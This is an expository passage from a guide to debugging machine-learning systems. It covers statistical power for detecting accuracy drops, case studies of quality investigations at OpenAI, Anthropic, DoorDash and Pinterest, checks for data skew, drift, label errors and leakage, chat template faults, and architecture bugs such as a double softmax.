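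Suppose one faulty server handles 1% of traffic, and accuracy on that server falls from 80% to 60%. For that server alone, n = 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 78.4, so 79 questions per arm are enough to detect the drop. Across all traffic, accuracy falls only from 80% to 79.8%, because the other 99% of requests are unaffected. To detect that smaller drop, the company would need about 630,000 questions per arm, or roughly 8,000 times as many. A dashboard that shows only the average could look normal for weeks while users of that server complain.

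A random sample of 7,900 answers should contain about 79 from the faulty server. The company can pick those out if its logs record which server gave each answer, so it does not have to send questions to that server directly. Without that record, the sample is nearly useless for finding the fault.

The company usually does not know which slice to suspect. If it tests 100 servers separately, about five healthy ones will look faulty by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm across all 100 tests near 5%, it must raise the threshold from 1.96 to 3.48, which increases the requirement to 187 questions per arm for each server. Shankar and Parameswaran describe a similar problem with monitors that test thousands of features separately and send engineers more alerts than they can interpret.

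Bisection also needs more than 79 questions per arm. With 79, a test misses a real drop one time in five, which is too often when the search depends on every result. To miss it only one time in a hundred, each test needs 184 questions per arm.

Average accuracy can also fall when nothing is wrong. Shankar and Parameswaran's taxi-tip model might be 80% accurate for rides in one neighbourhood and 50% accurate in another. With 300 rides in each, the average is 65%. If the mix shifts to 100 rides in the first and 500 in the second, the average falls to 55%, even though accuracy within each neighbourhood has not changed. An investigator who compares slices will see this at once.

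Far fewer questions are needed when both versions can be given the same ones. Kübler and colleagues explain that the formula for two separate samples overstates the uncertainty in this case, because most questions are easy or hard for both versions. Only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong carry information about a drop. If 2% of answers switch in one direction or the other, detecting the fall from 80% to 79.8% would take about 39,000 questions instead of 630,000 per arm, as long as 1% of them still go through the faulty server. Using this comparison on about 25,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.79 percentage points that would have been hard to distinguish from chance if they had treated the two scores as independent.

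### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

In October 2025, OpenAI used most of these steps to investigate a large live system, its coding agent Codex. In Codex, a language model reads and edits code and runs commands for a user. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and the Codex team say public complaints about its performance increased around the September 15 launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex. The company's usage figures and main product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem.

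The team first released a feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation through the system to the exact hardware that had run the model. Engineers were soon triaging more than 100 issues a day. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users so that they would encounter the same failures.

Next, the team reduced the number of things that could differ between requests. It removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn code on or off without a new release) and began removing another 80. Sixty flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, so removing them made later comparisons much simpler. But if one of the flags had been causing the problem, removing them all might have fixed it without showing which one was responsible.

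A dedicated squad then spent its working week proposing possible causes and testing them one at a time. It found several small problems:

| Suspect | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Older hardware | Ran the same tests on each type of hardware and modelled which request features went with users leaving | Slight performance problems; OpenAI withdrew the hardware |
| Compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary | Tested sessions with different numbers of summaries | Performance fell with each one, and more sessions were using them; OpenAI improved the method |
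| Constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens the model can choose | Examined reports of answers that changed language mid-sentence | A bug in under 0.25% of sessions; OpenAI prepared a fix |
| The software that passes requests to the model | Reviewed over 100 code changes and compared the raw tokens sent by versions months apart | Two extra newline characters, which the team judged harmless |
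| Changes to the instructions, and web search | Ran tests on each | No contribution to the complaints |

The team reported no single large cause, and Tibo attributes the complaints to a combination of small faults and gradual changes in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the post gives no figures for how much each problem contributed or whether complaints fell afterwards. The evidence that the older hardware was at fault is also modest. Users on those machines may have left for other reasons, although the direct tests supported the same conclusion.

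The sampling bug shows why the main metrics were of little help. If Codex normally succeeds in 80% of sessions and the bug made every affected session fail, overall success would have fallen by at most 0.2 percentage points. Detecting a drop of that size, the same as in the server example, takes about 630,000 sessions per arm. But users can easily notice and report a sentence that switches to Korean.

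Another fault became known in January 2026. Programs that Codex runs on a user's computer may need environment variables, which are named settings that tell them, for example, where to find software libraries. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) confirms that Codex had failed to pass on some of these variables, "causing 10x+ performance regressions". OpenAI thanked a user, John Zachary Fitch, for a detailed investigation.

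In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes running the same short command inside and outside Codex and finding that a variable set outside was missing inside. Programs that could not find their fast math library switched to a slow one without an error message. In his benchmark, a calculation took 0.24 seconds with the variable and 2.71 seconds without it.

By Fitch's timeline, this fault first shipped on October 1, about two weeks after complaints began to rise. It slowed programs on certain users' computers but did not make the model's answers worse. It was therefore not the single large cause that the October investigation had failed to find. Fitch also writes that OpenAI's specialists searched for weeks and missed the fault because their diagnostic tools started too late to observe it. OpenAI's records confirm the fault and the fix, but not Fitch's account of the search.

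The October team had tested every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards, including the first faulty release. If the test machines did not depend on the missing variables, the program would have run normally on all of them. The record included the version but probably not the relevant part of the user's environment.

### Where the procedure fails

Swapping parts works best when there is one fault. With two, replacing one faulty part leaves the other in place, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the replaced part was sound. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case in the company's own coding agent. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but the change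 kept clearing reasoning every turn. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short.

Each change affected different users, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic reversed the first change on April 7, while the second fault was still active, so anyone who judged the reversal by whether complaints stopped that day could have concluded that the reasoning setting was not at fault. It helps to sort complaints by symptom, date and slice before testing, and to run the procedure separately on each group. An agent that loses track of its task in a resumed session may have a different fault from one that gives short answers in a new session.

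Tests can also be too narrow to detect a fault. Anthropic had tested the instruction about short answers for several weeks without finding a drop in performance. It later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The method of comparison was sound, but the earlier tests had not covered the affected tasks.

Some faults disappear when an engineer tries to observe them. In the Codex environment fault, the code that removed the variables ran only in the released program. According to a comment in the code that OpenAI's *fix* deleted, developers skipped this step in debug builds, which they use to look for faults, so that it would not interfere with debugging. An engineer who ran a debug build would have found all the variables in place. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping serving faults at Anthropic,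 one of which changed depending on whether debugging tools were enabled.

Unrelated changes can hide a fault in the same way. When Anthropic tried to reproduce the loss of old reasoning, an internal experiment and a change to how the program displayed reasoning both made the fault harder to reproduce. The display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Nguyen and colleagues note that tools such as breakpoints, which pause a program so that an engineer can inspect it, are often inadequate for machine-learning systems. For faults of this kind, it is safer to run the exact released version without interfering with it and compare only its inputs and outputs.

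The procedure also cannot find a change that is missing from the list. This is a particular risk for companies that rent a model from a provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that even when customers select a fixed version, the provider may change the software, the hardware or the model behind it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the tested services offering Llama models deviated from the published weights. Some deviations may be deliberate, such as compression to save money. A customer who records only the model's name will not see them.

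To check for an unlogged change, the investigator can run the complete configuration from a date when the system worked, using the same saved inputs. If it now fails consistently, something outside the record has changed. The customer of a hosted model can prepare for this check by sending the provider a fixed set of questions every day and storing the results. Some providers also return log-probabilities, which reflect the probability the model assigned to each token. These can reveal changes too small to alter the answers. But they vary somewhat from run to run, and only 23% of the services that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

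## Checking the data and the assumptions about input

If replaying last week's applications suggests that the fault is in this week's inputs, staff may report "bad data", but that phrase covers four problems that need different repairs, often by different people.

### Telling the four problems apart

A different test identifies each of the four problems: wrong or missing labels, broken delivery or transformation of data, training–serving skew (live code that prepares a feature differently from the training code), and a real change in the world.

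| Problem | Test | Result that points to it | Whose knowledge the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing labels | Hide the recorded outcomes of a random sample of past loans and ask an expert to label them again | The new labels disagree with the recorded ones | A subject expert, such as a loan officer |
| Broken delivery or transformation | Follow individual records from their source to the model's input | A value changes or disappears where it should not | A data engineer |
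| Training–serving skew | Run the same raw applications through the training code and the live code | The features differ | A data engineer |
| A change in the world | Compare recent applicants and repayments with older ones | They differ, although the records match their sources and both paths agree | An ML expert and a subject expert |

Two of these tests require a data engineer because they depend on lineage (the chain of sources, jobs and code that a value passed through to reach the model). An ML expert may see that values in the income column have fallen to zero without knowing which of six overnight jobs last wrote to it.

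A data error can look like a real change in the world. If a lender's script fills in missing incomes with zeros, average income falls, as it might in a recession. The lender should therefore check records against their sources before it concludes that its applicants have changed. Wrong labels are easier to rule out. They affect the model only through training, so they can't explain a sudden fall in approvals unless the lender has recently retrained the model.

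*How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models* (Song, Miao and Kumar, 2024) describes how the delivery company DoorDash distinguished skew from a real change in its customers. The team measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A new ad-ranking model's AUC was 2.1% higher than the existing model's in offline tests but 1.8% lower on live requests. The team recomputed the features for those live requests with the training code and scored the requests again. If customers had changed, the new model should still have done badly, but its AUC was 2.05% higher than the existing model's, which suggested that the live features were at fault.

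The training code had used feature values from the previous day, but most live values were two or three days old. The live store also kept outdated values where the training data had blanks. Training on older values reduced the gap between offline and live AUC from 4.3% to 0.76%. The live model did not necessarily improve by that much, because using older values also lowered the offline score.

### A worked example of skew

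Suppose the credit bureau gives each applicant a rating from 0 to 100, and the ratings in the training data have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The training code converts each rating x into z = (x − 50) / 10, the number of standard deviations above the mean. The trained model computes s = 1.2z − 1 and turns the result into a probability of repayment, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

For a rating of 60, z is 1, s is 0.2 and p is 0.55. If the live code omits the scaling, the model uses 60 as z, so s is 71 and p is so close to 1 that a computer normally rounds it to exactly 1. An applicant rated 40 should get a probability of 0.10 but also gets almost 1. The formula accepts any number, so the program raises no error, and the lender approves nearly everyone.

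A range check on the value passed to the model would catch the fault, because no real applicant is 60 standard deviations above the mean. The same check on the raw rating would miss it, because 60 is a valid rating.

Smaller mistakes in scaling are harder to spot because the resulting scores can still be believable. If the live code scales each batch of applications by that batch's own mean and standard deviation, the same rating can have a different scaled value on different days. On a day when ratings average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, a rating of 60 becomes −1, and the applicant gets a score of 0.10 instead of 0.55. Google's *生产型机器学习系统*, a course on production machine-learning systems, suggests computing the mean and standard deviation once over the whole dataset and storing them as constants in the model.

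Teams also use the word "skew" differently. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to practice at Google, applies it to any difference in performance between training and live use, including one caused by changing data. It also gives a test for the narrower meaning. A model normally does somewhat worse on data from after its training period, but the same example should get exactly the same result in training and in live use. If the results differ, the cause is probably an engineering error.

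Pinterest found another form of skew in models that predict which ads lead to purchases or other actions. According to sysdesign-wiki, a site that summarises engineering posts, the new models had 20–45% less error offline, but live results were no better or slightly worse. Cheng, Wang and colleagues, who published their account in February 2026, first ruled out mistakes in the offline evaluation. They then raised the new model's share of traffic from about 20% to 70% to test whether the rest of the system had adapted to the old model. Neither this test nor a comparison of timeouts and delays explained why the offline gains did not appear in live results.

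The team found the fault when they compared the features in the training data with those available live. Several groups of features had never reached the live system. According to sysdesign-wiki, these included counts of visits related to purchases on other sites over the past 1, 7, 30 and 90 days. The model had learned to rely on the missing features, and its live predictions improved once the team supplied them. Better predictions did not always improve business results, because later stages of the ad system limited their effect.

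### Routine checks

A few checks catch many faults in delivery and transformation, and each misses something.

| Check | What to look for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Wrong column names, data types or categories | Monthly income in a column for yearly income, since both are numbers |
| Units | A median that jumps by a round factor, such as 12 or 100 | A few records in the wrong unit |
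| Range | Impossible values, such as an age of 190 | Values that are possible but wrong |
| Missing values | More blanks, or more default values such as 0 or −1 | Blanks that a script has filled with realistic numbers |
| Duplicates | The same loan number twice | The same loan under two numbers |
| Freshness | The date of the latest event in the table | A table in which only some rows are out of date |
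| Logged features against recomputed ones | Different values for the same application | A mistake that both paths share |

Some teams never write such checks. *MLmisFinder* (2026) describes a tool that searches code and flags any program that never compares the schemas of its training and test data.

Data should be checked for freshness because a model can keep working tolerably on old data. Zinkevich reports that a table used by Google Play went without updates for six months, and that refreshing it increased the app install rate by 2%.

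Comparing logged features with recomputed ones is the most direct check for skew. Almeida, writing for the digital bank Nubank, recommends logging the features that the live model received, generating training features for the same dates and joining the two by application. Differences in the joined table often suggest a cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Live value is 0 where the training value is blank | The two programs represent "none" differently |
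| Live value is usually too high | The live filter is too loose, for example counting unsettled purchases |
| Live value is usually too low | The live code covers a shorter period, such as since midnight instead of the last 24 hours |
| Application appears only in the live data | The lender is using the model on people it was not built for, such as repeat borrowers |
| Values differ only in distant decimal places | The programs round differently, which is usually harmless |

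The join has to keep applications that appear on only one side, or the fourth pattern will be missing from the results. As in a replay, the lender also needs the source tables as they stood on the day of the decision. Otherwise, it may find mismatches that no live applicant experienced.

Checks can also produce so many alarms that people ignore them. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a check at Meta that alerted engineers whenever the share of filled-in values for a feature fell by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method. With tens of thousands of features, some are broken at almost any time, and many barely affect the predictions.

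Their replacement groups features that tend to move together and raises an alarm only when a whole group looks unusual. In tests on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month, its alarms were on average 2.1 times as precise as those of an earlier method. It also helped with a performance drop that engineers had failed to explain for several days. Most of the model's 10,000 or more features had at least one odd statistic, but the engineers could tell that the fault involved sound once they recognised what the feature names in the most unusual group had in common.

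### When drift matters

Drift is a change over time in the data that a model receives, or in the relationship between those data and the outcome. Lenders often measure drift in a feature with the population stability index, or PSI. They divide the feature's values into bins and compare each bin's share of the training data, e, with its share of the live data, a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e)

Suppose 50% of applicants in the training data earned under $40,000, 30% earned between $40,000 and $80,000, and 20% earned more. This month the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The lowest bin contributes (−0.20) × ln 0.6 = 0.102, the middle bin contributes nothing, and the highest contributes 0.20 × ln 2 = 0.139. The population stability index is the sum, 0.24, which is above the common alarm threshold of 0.2.

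*Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, describes a simpler measure, the largest change in the share of any one value, which here would be 20 percentage points. Google researchers proposed it because product teams would find it easier to understand.

PSI can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, because a small sample rarely matches the training shares exactly. With ten equally full bins and n live records, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9/n. For 50 records that is 0.18, just below the threshold, and for 200 it is 0.045. At 50 records, a single feature has about a one-in-three chance of a false alarm, so a lender that monitors 14 unrelated features will get at least one false alarm almost every day.

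Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift, using a public dataset of adults' incomes and a PSI threshold of 0.2:

| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

Given these figures, which are averages over five repetitions, a lender with 50 applications a day should compare weekly or monthly totals. For smaller samples, Singh recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every sample size. But a test with a 5% false-alarm rate should average 1.5 such days in 30 even for one feature, so these counts may be unusually favourable. Singh also says a stricter threshold, adjusted for the number of features, substantially reduced false alarms,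 but the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without the adjustment.

A real shift can also be harmless, and it takes an ML expert to judge whether it is. Suppose the model is 80% accurate for the lowest income group, 85% for the middle group and 90% for the highest. With the original mix of applicants, overall accuracy is 83.5%. With the new mix, it should rise to 85.5%, even though the shift triggered a PSI alarm. This estimate assumes that people in each group repay as they did before, which a subject expert may have reason to doubt. If a recession makes borrowers default more often while their stated incomes stay the same, PSI for income will be zero but the model will still be wrong, which only new repayment records can show.

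*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) notes that whether a detectable change matters depends on how the application uses the predictions, so a threshold alone can't determine this. Of the 94 sources it reviews, 78 present a monitoring method or tool, but only nine of those 78 include an evaluation in live use, so there is little evidence for any standard threshold.

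### Checking labels

Checking labels takes someone who can judge the right answer. The lender's data engineer can confirm that a loan is marked as a default, but a loan officer has to decide whether a borrower who paid three weeks late should count as one. Some labels are also assigned too early. A loan made last month has had little time to default, so if the code labels every loan without a default as repaid, the newest loans will look unusually safe.

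An expert can't review every loan, so it helps to start with those that several models get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested this on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. According to one careful relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers in a group got wrong, 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Only 11% were hard examples in the usual sense, with one labelled object, a correct label and no classifier that recognised the object.

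Reviewing the model's failures is therefore an efficient way to find wrong labels but a poor way to estimate how common they are. The lender needs a separate random sample to estimate the rate. If an expert finds 22 wrong labels in a random sample of 200, the true rate is probably between about 7% and 16%.

Experts also disagree. A second relabelling of ImageNet put the error rate at 15.7%, and for 14% of images the two relabellings differed on whether the original label was right. Some cases have no clear answer. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) includes an object for which the combined human verdict was 19% "cup", 7% "bottle" and 73% "can't solve". In such cases it is better to record the uncertainty than to force a choice.

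AI models are not yet a safe substitute for the expert. In Guo's audit of another image collection, one person who could not see the original labels found about 10% of them wrong. Two AI models used as judges flagged only 4% of the labels as wrong and missed most of the errors the person found.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when training uses information the model should not have, either from the test data or from after the moment of prediction. It inflates test scores, so the model looks successful until the team puts it into use.

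If a model is right about 80% of new loans, but 10% of its test set is copies of training loans that it has memorised, its test accuracy will be 82%. A feature recorded after the loan was made can inflate test accuracy much more. The number of calls from the debt collection department predicts default very well, but it is always zero or blank when someone applies.

Splitting the data by date is the usual precaution against leakage from later periods. Zinkevich recommends that if training uses data up to January 5, the test should start on January 6. With a random split, the model would learn about a recession from some borrowers and then be tested on others from the same months. A date split doesn't prevent leakage through the feature that counts collection calls, however, because old test records contain it too. The data engineer has to check when each value first became available.

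Almeida treats a feature that is blank for every live request as a possible sign of leakage. Pinterest saw a similar pattern because its live system never received features that were available. A team can fix that problem by supplying the missing features, but it has to remove a leaked feature and retrain the model.

Public tests for language models can leak too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using a popular test in which models fix real bugs from public software projects. Model developers often train on the same projects, which made scores too high. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix. OpenAI also audited a group of tasks that models often failed, about 28% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed checks, which made scores too low by rejecting correct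 solutions.

### Input assumptions in language models

A language model also depends on the format of its input. A chat template is code that joins the instructions, the user's messages and earlier replies into a single text, with markers that show where each begins and ends. A tokeniser then converts the text into numbered tokens. If the template or tokeniser differs from the one used in training, the model can give worse answers without raising an error.

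*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing newline or an extra space can significantly degrade a model. OpenAI, however, judged two extra newlines harmless in its Codex investigation. After each generation step in training, Laguna's developers rebuild the conversation with the live template and require the result to match the training text exactly.

One case from 2025 involves Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model can make tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something, such as run a search. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls on a standard set of about 4,000 requests, but only 218 succeeded when an engineer ran the model in vLLM.

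The engineer applied the chat template outside vLLM and sent the resulting text to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault lay in how vLLM applied the template. For security, vLLM passed on only the options that the template code explicitly declared, so it silently dropped the one that marks the start of the model's reply. Without that marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text. A second fault turned empty messages into fragments of code in the prompt.

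After Moonshot corrected the template, successful calls rose to 971 or 1,007 (the post gives both figures). More than 300 calls still failed, partly because the model tried to use tools that were not included in the request. An earlier fault in Kimi K2's template had removed all previous tool calls from the conversation. In *Update tokenizer_config.json*, a Hugging Face discussion of the repair, a contributor reports that the score on a simulated airline service test rose from 14% to 50%.

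The developer's chat template isn't always the best choice. In *CaLLM* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 averaged 0.31 on one set of tasks with a generic format and 0.21 with its own chat template, but on another set its scores were almost equal. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), chat templates lowered accuracy on 200 mathematics questions for all six models tested, so an investigator should run the same questions in both formats. For a model hosted outside the developer's service, Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* also advises comparing the template with that service's output before release.

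A tokeniser should convert an end-of-text marker into one special token, but a faulty one may split it into ordinary tokens that the model does not treat as an ending. Moonshot's changelog, reproduced in FriendliAI (2025), records a July 2025 tokeniser update that allowed such markers to be converted correctly. An engineer can check for this fault by printing the token numbers that reach the model and comparing them with those from the developer's tokeniser.

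Every model also has a context limit, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. If a lender's program cuts long applications to fit, it may remove the instructions or the latest bank statement, and the model will answer from what remains. Engineers can detect these cuts by logging the number of tokens before and after this step.

The same thing can happen in fine-tuning. An example configuration in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets a maximum training length of 4,096 tokens. If a training example has 5,000 tokens of loan documents followed by a 200-token answer, a program that cuts the example off at the limit will discard the whole answer.

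Fine-tuning files can also be malformed in ways that a program accepts. A misspelt field name may leave every answer empty, or a conversion script may swap the user's messages with the model's replies. If the script leaves out the marker that ends a reply, the model may not learn when to stop. A data engineer can count empty fields, duplicates and examples over the length limit. An ML expert should then convert a few dozen training examples back from tokens into text and read them, including the parts the model will be trained to produce.

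## Checking the model's architecture

If the lender has ruled out its data, and swapping models shows that a redesigned neural network is causing the bad scores, the fault may lie in the architecture. This includes the type of model, the number and kind of layers, the connections between them, the activation functions and the initial weights. Each layer of a simple network passes its weighted sums through an activation function, such as the sigmoid, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Without activation functions, ten layers would amount to a single weighted sum.

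### Crashes and silent faults

If one layer produces 10 numbers per applicant and the next takes 12, the program stops with an error message that usually gives both sizes. Other mistakes produce an array of the right shape with the wrong contents. Suppose a table has one row for each of two applicants, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and the next step needs one column per applicant. Swapping rows and columns gives the rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). A programmer who calls the "reshape" function instead gets (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). Both results have three rows and two columns, so the program runs either way, but after the reshape the first applicant's column holds 1, 3 and 5, including a number from the second applicant's row.

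In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes accidentally mixing data between examples in a batch as a relatively common bug. The network typically still trains acceptably because it learns to ignore the data from other examples.

In *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, Jia, Zhong and colleagues created 1,832 faulty versions of a film-review classifier and its libraries, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus. About 60% ran without an observable error, and most of those had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. The changes affected every part of the program, so these results are not specific to architecture.

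### An extra softmax

A classifier with ten classes computes ten numbers called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it approaches 0 as that probability approaches 1.

The documentation for PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* says that the function expects logits and applies the softmax itself. If the model's last layer also applies one, the program runs softmax twice. The best the model can then do is to pass the loss function a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for each of the other nine, which the function treats as logits:

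loss = −ln(e¹ / (e¹ + 9e⁰)) = ln(1 + 9/e) ≈ 1.46

An untrained model that gives each of ten classes the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, with or without the fault. Training therefore seems to start well and then stalls.

| Classes | Loss when guessing equally | Lowest possible loss with the extra softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |

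The lender's scores would be misleading, even though a loss of 0.31 for its two classes, repaid and defaulted, could look like a decent result on hard data. The second softmax can't produce a probability above e/(e + 1), or 73%, so training pushes the first softmax towards 100% for every applicant whose true chance of repaying is higher than that. If the live system uses the first softmax's output as the score, an applicant with a 75% chance and one with a 99% chance both appear almost certain to repay.

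The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains that numerically stable versions of the loss need the original logits. The softmax can therefore belong to either the model or the loss, so the mistake is easy to make. In *Cross Entropy loss is not decreasing*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, an instructor says students often made this mistake. The user who started the thread had a loss stuck near 2.30 after 20 passes through the data. Removing the extra softmax lowered the loss but did not improve accuracy, so there was probably a second problem. Once the softmax is removed from the model, any live code that expects probabilities has to apply it itself.

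A loss can stall because of library code rather than a mistake by the user. According to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), standard library code loses precision when one model learns to copy another's probabilities and the two sets of probabilities become nearly equal.

### Gradients that vanish

The training program computes a gradient to decide how to change each weight, working from the last layer back to the first. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) gives the general rule that each step back multiplies the gradient by the layer's weights and by the slope of the activation function. The slope of a sigmoid is s(1 − s), where s is its output, which is never more than 0.25.

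In a chain of ten sigmoid layers with one unit each and every weight equal to 1, the gradient shrinks by a factor of at least 4 per layer. After all ten layers, it is at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth, of its original size, so the early layers barely learn. In wider layers, the gradient sums contributions from many units, so the shrinkage depends on the weights.

The same product limits how much the output can respond to the input. If two applicants' inputs differ by 1, their scores differ by less than a millionth. When one of them repaid and the other defaulted, the model can do little better than give both 50%, and the loss stays near 0.69 unless the weights grow much larger.

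Larger initial weights can offset the shrinkage, but they also push sigmoids towards the flat ends of their range, where the slope is close to zero. A common alternative to the sigmoid is the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and so has a slope of 1 for them. A learning rate that is too low also slows training, but it shrinks the steps in every layer by the same proportion.

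### Five checks in order

The checks start with those that take minutes and need no full training run.

| Check | If it fails | If it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Run one example through the model and print the array's shape after each layer | A layer has the wrong size or receives the wrong array | The arithmetic is possible, but values may be in the wrong places |
| Train on a handful of examples until the model has memorised them | The model, loss or training code is broken, or a setting such as the learning rate is far off | The model can connect inputs to labels, but may do badly on new cases |
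| Plot the size of each layer's outputs and gradients | The fault is probably near the layer where they vanish, explode or stay at zero | Every layer can learn, but one may use the wrong formula |
| Remove one component at a time and retrain | Results improve, so that component is harmful, alone or in combination | Results do not improve, so the component is sound or a second fault hides its effect |
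| Load the same weights into a known implementation and compare the two layer by layer | The first layer to differ contains a fault in one of the two versions | The model matches the reference, including any fault in the reference |

Checking whether the program mixes up data from different applicants requires more than one example. In Karpathy's test, the engineer runs several examples, sets the loss to the sum of one example's outputs, and computes the gradient back to the inputs. Only that example's inputs should have a nonzero gradient, unless the network includes a layer that combines examples by design. The same method shows whether a language model's prediction depends on later words that should be hidden from it.

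Karpathy runs the memorisation test on as few as two examples and expects the lowest achievable loss. The extra softmax is obvious here, because the loss stops at 1.46 even when every answer is right. A model that accidentally receives the correct answer as an input will pass this test easily, which is another reason to run the gradient test first.

A blog post, *dropout overfit sanity check* (2026), recommends about 1,000 examples instead, because a tiny set may not include long inputs or the padding that makes inputs equal in length. According to the post, the score should be near-perfect within 5,000 to 10,000 updates. For a model that generates text, the score should come from text the model writes by itself. During training, the model always receives the correct preceding words, so a low loss can hide errors that build up in live use. Testing two examples takes seconds, so it makes sense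 to do that before testing 1,000.

The post also advises leaving dropout on for this test, although engineers usually turn it off. Dropout randomly disables some units during training. Keeping it at about 10% improved generated text in two of the blogger's projects, which is too little evidence for a general rule, but it is easy to try.

Removing components takes longer because each version needs retraining, more than once if results vary by chance. Karpathy avoids much of this work by starting with a simple model and adding one component at a time.

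The engineer should compare logits as the last check. *Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations* (2025) moved networks between two libraries and found almost no difference in one network's outputs, because its final softmax hid small differences in the logits.

Some differences between a model and its converted version are only rounding. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that in 34 conversions using strict 32-bit arithmetic, logits changed by at most 0.0045 and no decisions changed. A conversion at that precision that changes decisions deserves investigation. One converter's default setting allows less precise arithmetic, and it changed nine of one model's decisions (0.11%) without any defect.

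At lower precision, *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio to separate faults from rounding. It runs the reference in both low and full precision to measure the error caused by rounding alone, then divides the tested version's error by that amount. The ratio was almost always below 1.5 for sound components and ranged from 3.13 to about 1,094 for those with known faults. Because errors carry forward to later components, the engineer looks for the first component after which the ratio stays high.

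### Fault or design choice

A model can pass all five checks and still be worse than another design. In the interviews by Humbatova and colleagues, "suboptimal network structure" came up 15 times, and in public posts it came up once. One interviewee's team assumed it needed at least four layers in each half of a network, then got better results with about half as many. This is a fault in their taxonomy, although the larger network worked as designed.

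For triage, it is more useful to call an architecture faulty if it departs from its specification or can't do something that any working version must do, such as memorise two examples. The extra softmax is a fault because it breaks the loss function's stated requirement. The ten sigmoid layers are a fault even if the code matches the plan, because the network can hardly learn. Using four layers where two would do better is a worse design choice rather than a fault. A model with no input for a co-signer's income could be either, depending on whether the lender specified that co-signers should count.

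The distinction affects how the lender plans the work. Fixing a bug has a clear end point, such as matching the reference, so a manager can assign it and expect it to be finished. A search for a better architecture may find nothing, so it needs a budget, a stop date and probably a mitigation in the meantime.

Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of issue it is. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that no level of accuracy indicates a bug in training, since every model makes some errors. An improvement after a change is also weak evidence that the old version was faulty. Jia and colleagues conclude that better results are not enough to show that a new setting or method is better, because training varies so much by chance.

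Reading the code is seldom enough to find the fault either. In the softmax example, both lines look correct, because classifiers often end in a softmax and cross-entropy is the usual loss. In the sigmoid example, every line is valid, and the problem appears only when someone multiplies the ten slopes. The person reading the code also needs to know what the library requires, what the published design specifies and what values a working model should produce, such as a loss of 2.30 before training and nearly 0 after memorising a few examples.

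An engineer without much training in machine learning can print tensor shapes or compare two implementations, but interpreting gradients or judging whether a different activation function would suit the task usually requires an ML expert.

### Transformers and ported models

Most current language models are transformers, networks built around a step called attention. For each token, attention computes a weighted average of information from other tokens. It sets the weights by comparing the token's query, a list of numbers, with the other tokens' keys, which are also lists of numbers. A mask excludes tokens that the model should not use.

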